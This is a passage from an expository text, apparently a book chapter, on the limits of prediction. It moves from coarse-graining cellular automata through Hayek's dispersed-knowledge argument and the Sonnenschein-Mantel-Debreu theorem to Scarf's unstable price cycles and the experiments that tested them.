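Israeli and Goldenfeld's main reply to Wolfram is that scientists seldom want to predict every detail. A meteorologist, for example, does not try to forecast the path of each air molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to *coarse-grain* all 256 elementary automata, which means describing them with fewer, larger-scale variables and dropping the finer detail.

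They grouped the cells into blocks of equal length and replaced each block with a single cell, whose colour depended on the pattern inside the block. They then searched for a rule that would predict the colours of these larger cells from one another exactly, for every starting row. The result had to be the same whether they ran the original automaton and then grouped its cells, or grouped the cells first and then ran the new rule.

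Rule 146 is a good example. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if all three cells were black, or if just one of its neighbours was black and the cell itself was white. Divide the row into blocks of three, and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. Nine black cells in a row then develop as follows, with the coarse-grained version on the right:

```
step 0    ... ### ### ### ...    . # # # .
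step 1    ..# .## ### ##. #..
step 2    .#. ..# ### #.. .#.
step 3    #.# .#. ### .#. #.#    . . # . .
```

The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black before. Rule 128 is very easy to predict, since every black region shrinks steadily from both ends.

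But this description reduces the eight possible patterns in a block to two, and treats all the scattered black cells in step 3 as white. If the starting row is random, the chance that three neighbouring blocks are all black is one in 512, so after a single coarse-grained step almost the whole row is white, while the cells underneath keep changing in an apparently random way. The prediction is exact, but soon all we learn from it is that no large black patches are left.

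Israeli and Goldenfeld could also keep more of the detail. A block of six cells has 64 possible patterns. Under Rule 146, they found two pairs of patterns whose differences had no lasting effect, and merging each pair left 62. With blocks of eleven cells, they could eliminate 652 of 2,048 patterns. These descriptions preserve the long-run behaviour of Rule 146, including its apparent randomness, so they make it only a little easier to predict. Rule 128 is simple because it leaves out differences that do have lasting effects. Changing one cell in a white block can alter the fine pattern over an ever larger area without changing the coarse-grained picture.

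### How many automata have a simpler description

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. They failed with the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. Rule 30 also has no known shortcut for its middle column.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes trivial cases. In Rule 110, for example, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. If each block of five cells is coloured black when it contains this sequence and white otherwise, every block is white after the start. This is a valid coarse-graining to Rule 0, which turns all cells white, but the two physicists admitted that it was trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008)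 describes Rule 110 as becoming "a much simpler predictable system". That is true, but the simpler system would not help anyone follow one of Rule 110's computations.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a much more efficient search to cover every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but 32 of these led to Rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, Rule 255, and so showed only that some sequence never appears. They still found none for the 16 rules that had no known coarse-graining. Nobody has a general way to prove that a rule cannot be coarse-grained at any block size, so it remains unclear whether these 16 rules cannot be coarse-grained or only need larger blocks.

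A better example is a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik, which is outside the elementary family and has cells with fourteen possible colours. Their design doesn't specify some of the rule's outcomes, and in those cases Israeli and Goldenfeld had the cell keep its colour. They then grouped the cells into blocks of two and found an exact description with only four colours, in which nothing ever changes. This description identifies three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity around them. Some questions about the automaton are undecidable, but it is easy to predict where those structures will be after a billion steps.

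The gap between this result and the one for Rule 110 shows that counting coarse-grainings is not enough. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney suggest judging them by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A coarse-graining in which every block is always the same colour scores zero on this measure.

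Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse-grainings, because an exact one has to satisfy very many conditions at once. With blocks of only two cells, they succeeded for about a third of the elementary rules. When they tried rules picked at random for cells of four colours, the number of patterns a two-cell block can have, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts.

They think this is because rules for blocks are far from random. Three neighbouring blocks of seven cells can form about two million patterns, but the outcomes for all of them follow from the eight outcomes of the original rule. A table that large with so little information in it must be full of regularities that a coarse-graining can exploit. In further experiments, the less information a rule contained for its size, the more likely they were to find a coarse-graining. This was still true when they excluded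 trivial cases by requiring half the patterns to map to each colour. They concluded that almost every automaton probably has a coarse-grained description at a large enough scale, but their evidence was numerical and they had no proof.

Their method was also stricter than most science. They accepted only descriptions that were always exactly right, while engineers and economists are often happy with ones that are roughly right most of the time. Even Rule 30 has regularities of this looser kind. About half the cells computed so far in its middle column are black, although nobody has proved that this continues.

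Irreducibility, where it exists, therefore prevents anyone from predicting every detail with little computation, but an irreducible system can still have useful laws for the whole, as Albert and Culik's automaton does. Nor can we assume that every complex system has a simple large-scale description. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) compares a human being with a gas made of the same molecules. The gas takes longer to describe molecule by molecule. At the scale people can see, though, its random motions average out, and its temperature and pressure describe its behaviour well. The human is still complicated at that scale, because the parts of a body work together.

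Markets have some features of each. Traders' mistakes tend to cancel out when they are independent, but may not when traders watch one another, as the buyers did in Smith's seller-only experiment, or have to sell because others are selling. Rule 184, a very simple model of one-lane traffic, shows that a large-scale description can be useful even when the parts affect one another. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into blocks of two cells and recorded only how many cars each block held. This hides the exact position of each car but still gives an exact rule for how empty road, flowing traffic and jams develop.

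Anyone predicting what one of these automata will do knows its rule and can see the whole starting row, but nobody has ever had such complete information about an economy.

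## Knowledge that no one holds as a whole

F. A. Hayek thought that coping with this lack of information was the main task of any economy. His argument grew out of a dispute over whether a government could plan production without markets. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not, because without market prices for machines and raw materials, planners could not tell a wasteful way of making something from a good one. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set those prices itself. The board would announce a price for everything, tell factory managers to act on it, and then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up.

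### Why planners cannot collect the facts

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody knows everyone's preferences and every available resource. These facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people possess. *Dispersed knowledge* means facts that matter to the whole but that many people hold in fragments and nobody gathers in one place. Hayek granted that if one person did know everything relevant, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions that the answer must meet.

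Hayek allowed that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was thinking of more ordinary facts, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty or which machine is idle this week. He thought knowing about the idle machine could be as useful to society as knowing a better way to build one.

These facts can't all be sent to the capital as statistics, because officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. For example, a merchant who needs space on a ship leaving Lisbon on Thursday can't use a figure for a country's total shipping capacity.

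Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. If circumstances rarely changed, a government could draw up a plan and keep to it for years, and scattered knowledge would matter little. He thought national totals look steady because people make small adjustments every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. He concluded that these decisions have to be made by the "man on the spot", who knows little about the rest of the economy but can learn most of what he needs from prices.

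This is a strong argument against a plan that fixes how much of everything each factory gets. It is weaker against Lange's proposal, because his board would only have to watch for shortages and surpluses, not know everybody's circumstances. Hayek had already objected in 1940 that such a board would change its prices too seldom and set one price for goods that differed in quality or location. The officers who recommended prices in Radford's camp had run into similar trouble. How badly a national board would do depends on how quickly it could react and how finely it could divide up goods, and nobody can settle that by logic alone.

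Hayek also disputed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that when consumers value the things they buy, they automatically value the means of producing them too. If so, planners could in theory work out what a machine is worth without a market for machines. Hayek answered that this conclusion follows only for someone who knows all the valuations at once, along with how scarce each machine and material is. He thought economists made this mistake because they have all the facts from the start in their own models.

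### Three users of tin

Hayek's best-known example is about tin. He supposed that tin becomes scarcer somewhere in the world, and that its users respond correctly without knowing why it is scarcer. He gave no numbers, so those in the table below are invented. User A, for instance, would pay up to $90 for a first tonne each month, $60 for a second and $30 for a third.

| User | First tonne | Second tonne | Third tonne |
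|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| B | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| C | $70 | $40 | $10 |

Suppose that mines supply six tonnes of tin a month. The six most valuable uses are worth $90, $80, $70, $60, $50 and $40, so the tin does the most good if each user gets two tonnes. Any price between $30 and $40 leads to this allocation. At $35, each user buys a second tonne but not a third.

Then a mine closes and the supply falls to four tonnes. At $35 the users still want six, an excess demand of two tonnes, so those who fear going without will offer more. Supply and demand match again once the price is between $50 and $60 (whether real prices settle there is a separate question). At $55, A still buys two tonnes, but B and C each give up their second tonne, worth $50 to B and $40 to C. The total loss of $90 is the smallest possible. An official who took one tonne each from A and B would have caused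 a loss of $110. To avoid that mistake, he would need to know what a second tonne was worth to each of the three.

B and C don't need to know that a mine has closed. They would have done the same if the mine had stayed open and a new user had appeared who would pay $100 for one tonne and $95 for another. The six most valuable uses would then be worth $100, $95, $90, $80, $70 and $60, and the price would again be between $50 and $60.

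Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of the tin shortage does not matter. As users of tin switch to substitutes, the substitutes become scarcer, so people look for substitutes for those too, and the change spreads through the economy although hardly anyone involved knows what started it. He called this a "marvel" and admitted choosing the word to shock readers who took prices for granted. He claimed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone, though not that they adjust perfectly.

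### What prices leave out

The same example shows why an economy is hard to explain. An economist might have a complete record of every price and purchase in this market but never have seen the table. When the price was $35, each user bought two tonnes. When it was $55, A bought two and the others bought one each. The economist can work out that a second tonne is worth between $35 and $55 to B and to C, and that each of the four tonnes still in use is worth at least $55 to its buyer.

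Now suppose another mine closes, leaving three tonnes, so one of the three users must give up a tonne. It will be A, whose second tonne is worth only $60, and the price will rise to between $60 and $70. The economist knows the rule by which this market works and everything that has happened in it, but cannot tell from these which user will cut back.

The economist could ask the users, but some of the facts are hard to put into words. The $50 that B would pay for a second tonne might depend on a foreman who can tell by looking at a joint how little solder it needs, but couldn't explain how. The philosopher Scott Scheall points out in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015) that Hayek's theory of knowledge had room for *tacit knowledge*, which people show in their actions without being explicitly aware of it. B may not have a figure in mind until the price reaches $55 and the firm has to decide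 whether it can manage with less.

This problem is separate from computational irreducibility. Anyone who had the table could predict the price of tin with a few seconds of calculation. With Rule 30, no facts are missing and the difficulty is in the calculation. A trained neural network is more like Rule 30 in this respect, because its makers can read all its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

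### How few numbers a price system needs

Hayek asserted that prices reduce how much each person needs to know, but he did not prove it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made the claim precise, and Mount and Reiter developed it further in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974).

Mount and Reiter were interested in what happens when an institution needs more information than it can handle, and gave an American law on defence contracts as an example. The law let the government recover excess profits, and told a board to consider factors such as each firm's efficiency, technical expertise and value to national defence. To do this properly, the board would have had to study how each contractor made its products and how well other firms could have made them. Mount and Reiter thought that a board without enough staff would probably do some easier task instead. In an extreme case, its decisions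 might be unrelated to the factors the law listed.

In Mount and Reiter's model, each person at first knows only their own tastes, possessions and methods of production. People then exchange messages until they reach one that everybody accepts, and this message determines who gets what. Each person decides whether to accept by looking only at the message and their own circumstances. Mount and Reiter asked how large the messages must be for the outcome to be *Pareto-optimal*, which means that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

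In a competitive market, the message consists of the prices and everybody's trades, and each person checks only whether their own trade is the best they can afford at those prices. Suppose there are *K* traders and *L* goods. One good can serve as money, so there are *L* − 1 prices. Each trader's purchases must equal their sales in value, so *L* − 1 numbers are enough to describe their trade, and the last can be worked out. The last trader's trades also follow from everyone else's, because whatever one person buys another must sell. The total is therefore

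(*L* − 1) + (*K* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *K*(*L* − 1).

The tin market has two goods, tin and money, and four traders if we count the mines as a single seller. The formula gives four numbers: the price and the three users' purchases. For an economy with 1,000 traders and 100 goods, it gives 99,000.

The alternative is to send a planner all the facts. In the simplest case the theorists used, each person spends fixed shares of their wealth on the different goods. Describing one person then takes *L* numbers for what they own and *L* − 1 for the shares, or 199,000 numbers for everyone in the same economy. The competitive message is shorter by only about half. But real tastes are far more complicated, and a full description might be arbitrarily long, while the competitive message stays the same size.

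Mount and Reiter proved that no process that meets certain technical conditions can reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with a smaller message than the competitive process. The conditions mainly prevent someone from packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. Otherwise, any amount of information could count as a single number. Hurwicz independently reached a similar result. In *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, Jordan (1982) proved that the competitive process is the only one that achieves this minimum, if nobody may end up worse off than they started and some further technical conditions hold. For comparison, he considered a process that maximises a particular measure of total welfare. That process needs *KL* numbers, one more for each trader than the competitive process.

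One step in Jordan's proof shows that a message of the minimum size cannot reveal anything beyond the trades and the prices. Prices are easy to communicate because they leave out the reasons behind them, so an economist who wants to know those reasons has to look elsewhere.

These theorems support Hayek less than they might seem to. They concern how many numbers must be communicated, which is the same whether traders or a planning board announce the prices, so they support Lange's scheme as much as a free market. They also leave out the work of finding the right prices. Segal (2006) describes this research as being about verifying that an outcome is efficient when people's preferences are *convex*, which roughly means that they like a mixture of goods at least as much as extremes. According to Mount and Reiter, Hurwicz had also found that larger messages are necessary in a case where one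 person's actions directly affect another, as with pollution.

The basic model also leaves out people who send misleading messages to get a better deal. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that taking such incentives into account generally requires a larger message space. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he found most appealing, but fails under others. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the same minimum from simple exchange to economies with production, again under convexity.

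### Predicting a pattern

If economists can never collect all the relevant facts, they need another standard for a good explanation, and Hayek spent much of his later career trying to supply one. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), he complained that writers on scientific method had taken almost all their examples from classical physics. He suspected that other sciences used different methods because their situations differed, rather than because they were less advanced.

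Hayek proposed instead an *explanation of the principle*, which accounts for how a kind of outcome comes about without giving the details of any one case. Its counterpart is *pattern prediction*, which covers the kind of outcome a system will show but not the particular outcome. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek (1964) thought that Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best example, because it describes a general pattern whose details nobody can ever fill in.

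Hayek compared such theories to algebra. An equation with unknown numbers still describes a class of possible results and excludes others. In the tin market, we can say without seeing the table that if four tonnes are available, the price will lie between the fourth and fifth highest values that users place on a tonne. With the table, we can say that it will lie between $50 and $60. Hayek thought that economists would often be unable to fill in the numbers. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he noted that the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who had helped to develop the equations for a whole economy, had called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could find all the data for them. Spanish scholars of the sixteenth century had similarly written that only God knew the mathematical price of a thing.

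Physicists also study systems with far too many parts to measure, but they can often use averages. Hayek explained the difference with a distinction he took from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In a system of *unorganised complexity*, such as a gas, we only need to know how common each kind of part is. In a system of *organised complexity*, the result also depends on how the parts are connected. Suppose that ten firms each owe a million dollars. If they owe it to ten separate banks, one bankruptcy may hurt only one bank. But if each firm owes the money to the next, one bankruptcy may bring down several others, even though the average debt is the same. In the 1964 essay, Hayek similarly argued that statistics about a large number of computers would teach us little unless we also knew their programs.

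Near the end of his Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict who would win. We can't find these things out, so nobody can predict the result scientifically, however well they understand the effects of tiredness or distraction. But someone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and know what kinds of actions to expect.

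### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek told his Nobel audience that the main difficulty in sciences such as economics was finding the particular facts to put into theories, rather than formulating the theories. Scheall calls this the *data problem*, and argues that Hayek's own work also implies a *theory problem*. A theory may leave out something that affects the outcome, and then even complete data would not yield a precise prediction.

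In the tin market, an economist who knows how the market works but has never seen the table has a data problem. An economist who has the table can still be wrong if their theory includes only what users need this month. Suppose that B expects tin to cost $75 next month. If storage costs nothing, B will pay up to $75 for an extra tonne to keep until then. The four highest offers become $90, $80, $75 and $70, so the price will be between $60 and $70, and A will lose a second tonne. The second economist will predict a price between $50 and $60, despite having every number the theory requires.

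According to *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, theories with gaps of this kind can make only *partial* pattern predictions, which are weaker than Hayek's. With enough gaps, a theory predicts nothing of interest. But some gaps matter more than others, and it is impossible to say in general whether a more complete theory with little data will do better than a less complete one with a lot. Hayek criticised John Maynard Keynes in the early 1930s for publishing a treatise on money that contained no theory of capital. Keynes agreed that a perfected theory would include one, but said that his own was adequate for his purposes at the time.

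The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A better survey may help with missing data, but it won't reveal that economists have forgotten about stockpiling. They may not notice such a gap until a prediction fails, and even then they may blame the data. Hayek therefore seems too generous to economists when he confidently treats facts as the real difficulty, because economists also disagree about which facts are relevant.

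### Whether a pattern prediction can be wrong

Hayek argued that a pattern prediction, however vague it may seem, can be refuted because it excludes some events. If the players in what we took to be a football match all began carrying the ball in their hands, we would have to admit we were wrong about the game. Hayek was sensitive to the charge that nothing could refute such predictions because he admired the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

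Hayek's economic example in his Nobel lecture was unemployment, which he blamed on wages and prices that did not match the demand for different kinds of work. He could not say what the right wages would be, but he said his theory would be false if wages rose generally, with a constant supply of money, and unemployment did not follow. Yet he also said that economists could not statistically test the claim that departures from equilibrium prices leave goods unsold and workers unemployed, because nobody knows the equilibrium prices. These statements are just about compatible, since one can check a consequence of a theory without measuring every quantity in it. But if wages rose and unemployment did not, a defender could always suggest that workers had become more productive at the same time, or that the old wages had been too low.

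Price ceilings provide a cleaner test. Suppose that tin has been selling for $55 and the government forbids anyone to charge more than $45. An economist who has never seen the table can predict that, if supply and demand have not shifted, users will want more tin than is available. They will want five tonnes when there are at most four. If the government enforced the ceiling and every user could still buy as much as they wanted, the prediction would be wrong. The prediction does not cover which users would go short, or by how much.

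Even when a precise prediction fails, the failure alone cannot refute the theory behind it. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* uses the example of the black swans that Europeans found in Australia, which seemed to disprove the belief that all swans are white. A stubborn believer could have replied that the Australian climate was affecting the bird watchers' eyesight. Other theories also leave room for such excuses, but Hayek's leave more than most because so many of the relevant facts are unknown. The critic is right that pattern predictions are easier to protect from the evidence, but evidence can still count against them.

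Some pattern predictions can also become more exact. The introduction to a reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay gives the example of chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny initial differences lead to very different results later. Although nobody can predict the distant future of such a system in detail, researchers can predict the conditions under which its behaviour will change from orderly to chaotic, and test that prediction by measurement.

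### Cheap data and fast computers

Hayek wrote in 1945, when compiling national statistics took months of clerical work. Lange thought computers had since made his argument obsolete. In an essay published after his death in 1965, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second. Hayek agreed in 1974 that computers would make the calculation easy, but said the real difficulty had always been finding all the facts.

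Local facts have become much easier to find. A shipping company can now record the empty space on every vessel, and a retailer can see what each of its shops sold in the last hour. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (Phillips and Rozworski, 2019) argues that firms such as Walmart and Amazon already plan internally on the scale of national economies, and that this shows large-scale planning can work. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) suggests that artificial intelligence could favour centralised decisions by turning some local know-how into data that others can use and by helping a central office process far more information.

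The usual reply to the Walmart argument is that such firms plan using prices from outside markets. Walmart can compare two suppliers of tinned soup because both quote prices, which already reflect what tin is worth to everyone else. A government that replaced all these markets would lose that help unless it set prices as Lange proposed.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde makes a different objection in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that without markets, people would have too little reason to reveal what they know or to discover anything new. If an official asked the tin users what a second tonne was worth to them and gave the tin to whoever named the highest figure, C could exaggerate and say $100. C has no reason to exaggerate when buying at the market price, because C would have to pay $55 for a tonne worth only $40 to C.

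Economists who only want to explain a market are in a better position than planners, since they can study what people bought instead of asking them. If the price of tin moved up and down often enough, they could work out nearly every number in the table from purchase records. But observing all those prices takes time, and the numbers may change in the meantime. B may find a substitute for tin, or C's customers may want something else. Purchase records therefore help most where people's circumstances are stable. A supermarket can use ten years of receipts to forecast next week's milk sales very well, but those receipts are much less useful for predicting sales of a product that nobody has sold before.

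## From individual behaviour to the behaviour of the market

Suppose economists got past these problems and learned exactly what every person owned and what they would choose from any set of options. Suppose also that everybody chose consistently. The market could still have more than one equilibrium, or prices that did not move towards equilibrium, as three economists proved in the early 1970s.

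### Adding up rational consumers

A person's excess demand has two simple properties. The first is *homogeneity*: if all prices double, the person's goods sell for twice as much and everything they want costs twice as much, so they make the same trades. The second is *Walras's law*: a person who spends all they earn buys goods worth exactly as much as the goods they sell, so if we multiply their excess demand for each good by its price, the results add up to zero. Adding up everyone's excess demand preserves both properties, so the market has them too.

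Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, note that smooth individual demand has only one further set of properties, the *Slutsky conditions*. The most important of these applies when the price of a good such as bread rises and a buyer receives just enough extra money to afford what she bought before. If she chooses consistently, she won't buy more bread, and will usually buy less. Without that compensation, a price change also makes people richer or poorer, and they may react to that in very different ways. A higher bread price makes a baker richer, for example, and he may keep more of his own loaves. Because of these *income effects*, the Slutsky conditions do not carry over to the market.

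Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little ordinary assumptions about individual consumers restrict total demand in a market. In Debreu's version of the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, we scale prices so that their squares add up to one, which is harmless because excess demand depends only on relative prices. Take any continuous function that gives an excess demand for each of *L* goods at every set of prices and obeys Walras's law. For any small positive number *ε*, there is an economy of *L* consumers whose total excess demand equals that function wherever every price is at least *ε*. All of these consumers have ordinary preferences. They want more of every good, their preferences do not jump, and they like a mixture of two equally good collections of goods better than either one.

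The proof constructs a suitable consumer for each good. At prices *p*, consumer *i* sells some of every good in proportion to its price and spends the proceeds on good *i*. Her trade, written as a list of changes in each good, is *β*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*p*), where *e*ᵢ is one unit of good *i* and *β*ᵢ is the size of the trade. Prices are scaled so that their squares add up to one, so *e*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ*p* both cost *p*ᵢ and her purchases cost exactly what her sales bring in. Her choices are consistent however *β*ᵢ varies with prices, as long as it stays positive. If at prices *p* she could have afforded the trade she makes at some other prices *q*, then good *i* must be cheaper at *p* than at *q*. Her choices therefore cannot form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

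Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on be the excess demands we want these consumers to produce. Set *β*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ + *θp*ᵢ, where *θ* is large enough to make every *β* positive. When we add up the trades, Walras's law makes the extra terms cancel, and the total is exactly *f*. A large enough *θ* exists only if no price comes too close to zero, which is why the theorem needs *ε*. The rest of the proof constructs preferences that lead to these choices.

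Someone could therefore draw a wavy curve that crosses zero seven times, and it would be the excess demand of some pair of rational consumers for one of two goods. Each crossing is an equilibrium. Rationality still guarantees at least one. In *Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu gives a theorem that an equilibrium exists whenever excess demand is continuous, bounded below and consistent with Walras's law, provided that people collectively want every good, so that shortages grow without limit as a price falls towards zero. But rationality alone does not determine how many equilibria there are, or whether prices will move towards any of them.

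The theorem shows that people's rationality is not a good enough reason to expect the market they form to be orderly. It does not show that real markets are badly behaved, because whoever applies it can choose the consumers' tastes and belongings freely.

### Three consumers who never settle

More than a decade before the theorem, *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) described an economy in which prices never settle. The economy has only three goods and three consumers. Consumer 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, so an extra unit of one is useless to her without an extra unit of the other. Likewise, consumer 2 owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and consumer 3 owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts.

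Consumer 1's income is *p*₁, the price of the unit she owns, and a pair of one unit of each good she wants costs *p*₁ + *p*₂. She therefore ends up with *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of each. Consumer 3 similarly wants *p*₃/(*p*₁ + *p*₃) of good 1. Adding these two demands and subtracting the one unit that exists gives the excess demand for good 1:

*f*₁ = *p*₁(*p*₃ − *p*₂) / ((*p*₁ + *p*₂)(*p*₁ + *p*₃)).

The formulas for the other two goods follow by replacing 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1. If all three prices are equal, every excess demand is zero and each consumer ends up with half a unit of each good she wants. This is the only equilibrium, apart from multiplying all the prices by the same number.

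At prices of 1, 1 and 2, consumer 1 wants half a unit each of goods 1 and 2. Consumer 2 has an income of 1, and a unit each of goods 2 and 3 costs 3, so she wants a third of a unit of each. Consumer 3 has an income of 2 and wants two-thirds of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Total demand for good 1 is 7/6 of a unit, an excess demand of 1/6. Excess demand is −1/6 for good 2 and zero for good 3.

Good 3 costs twice as much as either of the others, yet nothing pushes its price down. The high price makes consumer 2 buy a third of a unit instead of the half she would buy in equilibrium. But it also makes consumer 3 richer, so she keeps two-thirds of a unit instead of half, and total demand for the good is unchanged.

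Now suppose that each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, which is a simple version of Walras's account. The product of the three prices then changes at the rate

*p*₂*p*₃*f*₁ + *p*₁*p*₃*f*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*f*₃.

If we put in the formulas and give the three terms the common denominator (*p*₁ + *p*₂)(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*p*₃ + *p*₁), the numerator is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ multiplied by

(*p*₃² − *p*₂²) + (*p*₁² − *p*₃²) + (*p*₂² − *p*₁²),

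which is zero. The product of the prices therefore never changes. Walras's law keeps the sum of their squares constant too.

Prices that start at 1, 1 and 2 have a product of 2, and their squares add up to 6. The only equal prices whose squares add up to 6 are about 1.41 each, and their product is about 2.83. Prices that start at 1, 1 and 2 can therefore never reach the equilibrium. They can only travel round it on a closed curve, passing through these points in turn before returning to the start:

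| Prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 | Excess demand for good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

At each point, the most expensive good has no excess demand, one of the two cheaper goods is about to become the most expensive, and the other is getting even cheaper.

Prices can circle an equilibrium only when there are at least three goods. With two, there is a single relative price, which can only rise or fall. Scarf listed two-good economies among the few cases that economists had already proved stable. This may partly explain why prices settled so easily in Smith's classroom, where students traded one good for money.

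The instability also doesn't depend much on these consumers wanting goods in rigid pairs. Scarf constructed other examples with smooth preferences, in which a consumer will accept more of one good in place of another, though not easily. Prices still failed to converge, and small changes in the consumers' tastes or belongings did not restore stability. He concluded that "instability is a relatively common phenomenon", although he admitted that it was hard to say exactly which markets would be unstable.

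### Prices that circle in the laboratory

Scarf offered three interpretations of his examples. Real markets might be unstable in the same way, and this might even contribute to business cycles. The rule for changing prices might be wrong, especially because it leaves out saving and interest. Or real consumers might be more alike than those in his examples, with wants that fit together better.

Walras's rule is unrealistic in assuming that nobody trades until prices have settled. Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, tested whether Scarf's cycles would appear without that assumption. They set people's pay to give them the preferences of Scarf's three consumers, and let them trade in a double auction, as Smith's students had. Cash was one of the three goods. In the version that produces cycles, one type of trader started with 10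 units of good A and earned money only by ending up with one unit of A for every two of B. A second type started with 20 units of B and needed B and cash, and the third started with 400 units of cash and needed cash and A. The equilibrium prices were 40 for A and 20 for B.

The average price in each period followed the path that Scarf's equations predict. Prices circled the equilibrium when the equations implied they would, and in the predicted direction. Within a single period, however, Anderson and colleagues saw only a weak tendency for prices to follow the path.

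The experimenters could stop the cycles without changing anyone's tastes. *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets* (Plott, 2001) describes replications with fifteen traders, five of each type, in which only the starting goods differed. Prices circled clockwise when each trader started with one of the two goods they wanted, circled anticlockwise when each started with the other, and converged when each started with the good they had no use for. In one of the sessions that converged, the price of one good rose to about twice its equilibrium value of 40, but by the fourth period both prices were almost exactly at their predicted equilibrium values. Income effects explain the difference. When traders start with a good they have no use for, a rise in its price makes them richer, but they spend the extra money on other goods, so nothing offsets the fall in everyone else's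 demand for it.

In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay repeated the cycling version with six new groups of fifteen people. Most groups traded for fifteen periods of four minutes each. In every group, prices started below the equilibrium and circled it anticlockwise. They then estimated how much each price change depended on excess demand and how much it was a move straight towards the equilibrium. Excess demand had a strong effect (coefficient 0.564, standard error 0.067), but the effect of distance from equilibrium could not be distinguished from zero (coefficient 0.021, standard error 0.013).

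The cycles reduced the gains from trade. These groups captured 77 per cent of the possible gains, but even completely wrong prices would give about 67 per cent. They captured only 31 per cent of the possible gains above that baseline. The gains were also very unequal, with 51 per cent going to the traders who started with good A and about 21 per cent to those who started with good B.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the prices in these experiments circle forever. Plott thought they might be spiralling very slowly inwards, and no session had lasted long enough to tell. In *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018) changed the preferences and starting goods so that the equations implied an outward spiral, which nobody could mistake for slow convergence. Prices did spiral outwards, until they hit a boundary far from the equilibrium.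 Trading then stopped, although people could still have gained from it. The price of a good depended mainly on the excess demand for that good, as Walras had supposed, and only slightly on the excess demand for others.

These results are impressive because the equations describe a procedure that nobody in the experiments was following. Plott reports that when experimenters have actually run Walras's procedure, in which someone calls out prices and collects responses before any trade takes place, it has failed in markets with several goods. People answer strategically, and in many such experiments nobody traded at all. The equations therefore predict what happens in a double auction much better than we would expect from the procedure they describe, and theorists still lack a good explanation of why.

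Changing the trading rules can also remove the cycles. Kumar and Shubik (*Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, 2004) showed that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule for adjusting prices and stable under another. Goeree and Lindsay tried a market in which each participant stated how much they would buy at every price on a list, and a computer then found prices at which everybody's plans were compatible. Average prices were 40.6 and 22.2, close to the equilibrium, and the traders captured 95 per cent of the possible gains.

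Participants have to do much more in this market than in a double auction, since they have to think about prices that may never occur. The software also forced each list into a shape that allowed at most one solution, which suited Scarf's economy but might not suit another. Even so, the experiment shows that the consumers' tastes and belongings do not make cycles inevitable.

### More than one place to settle

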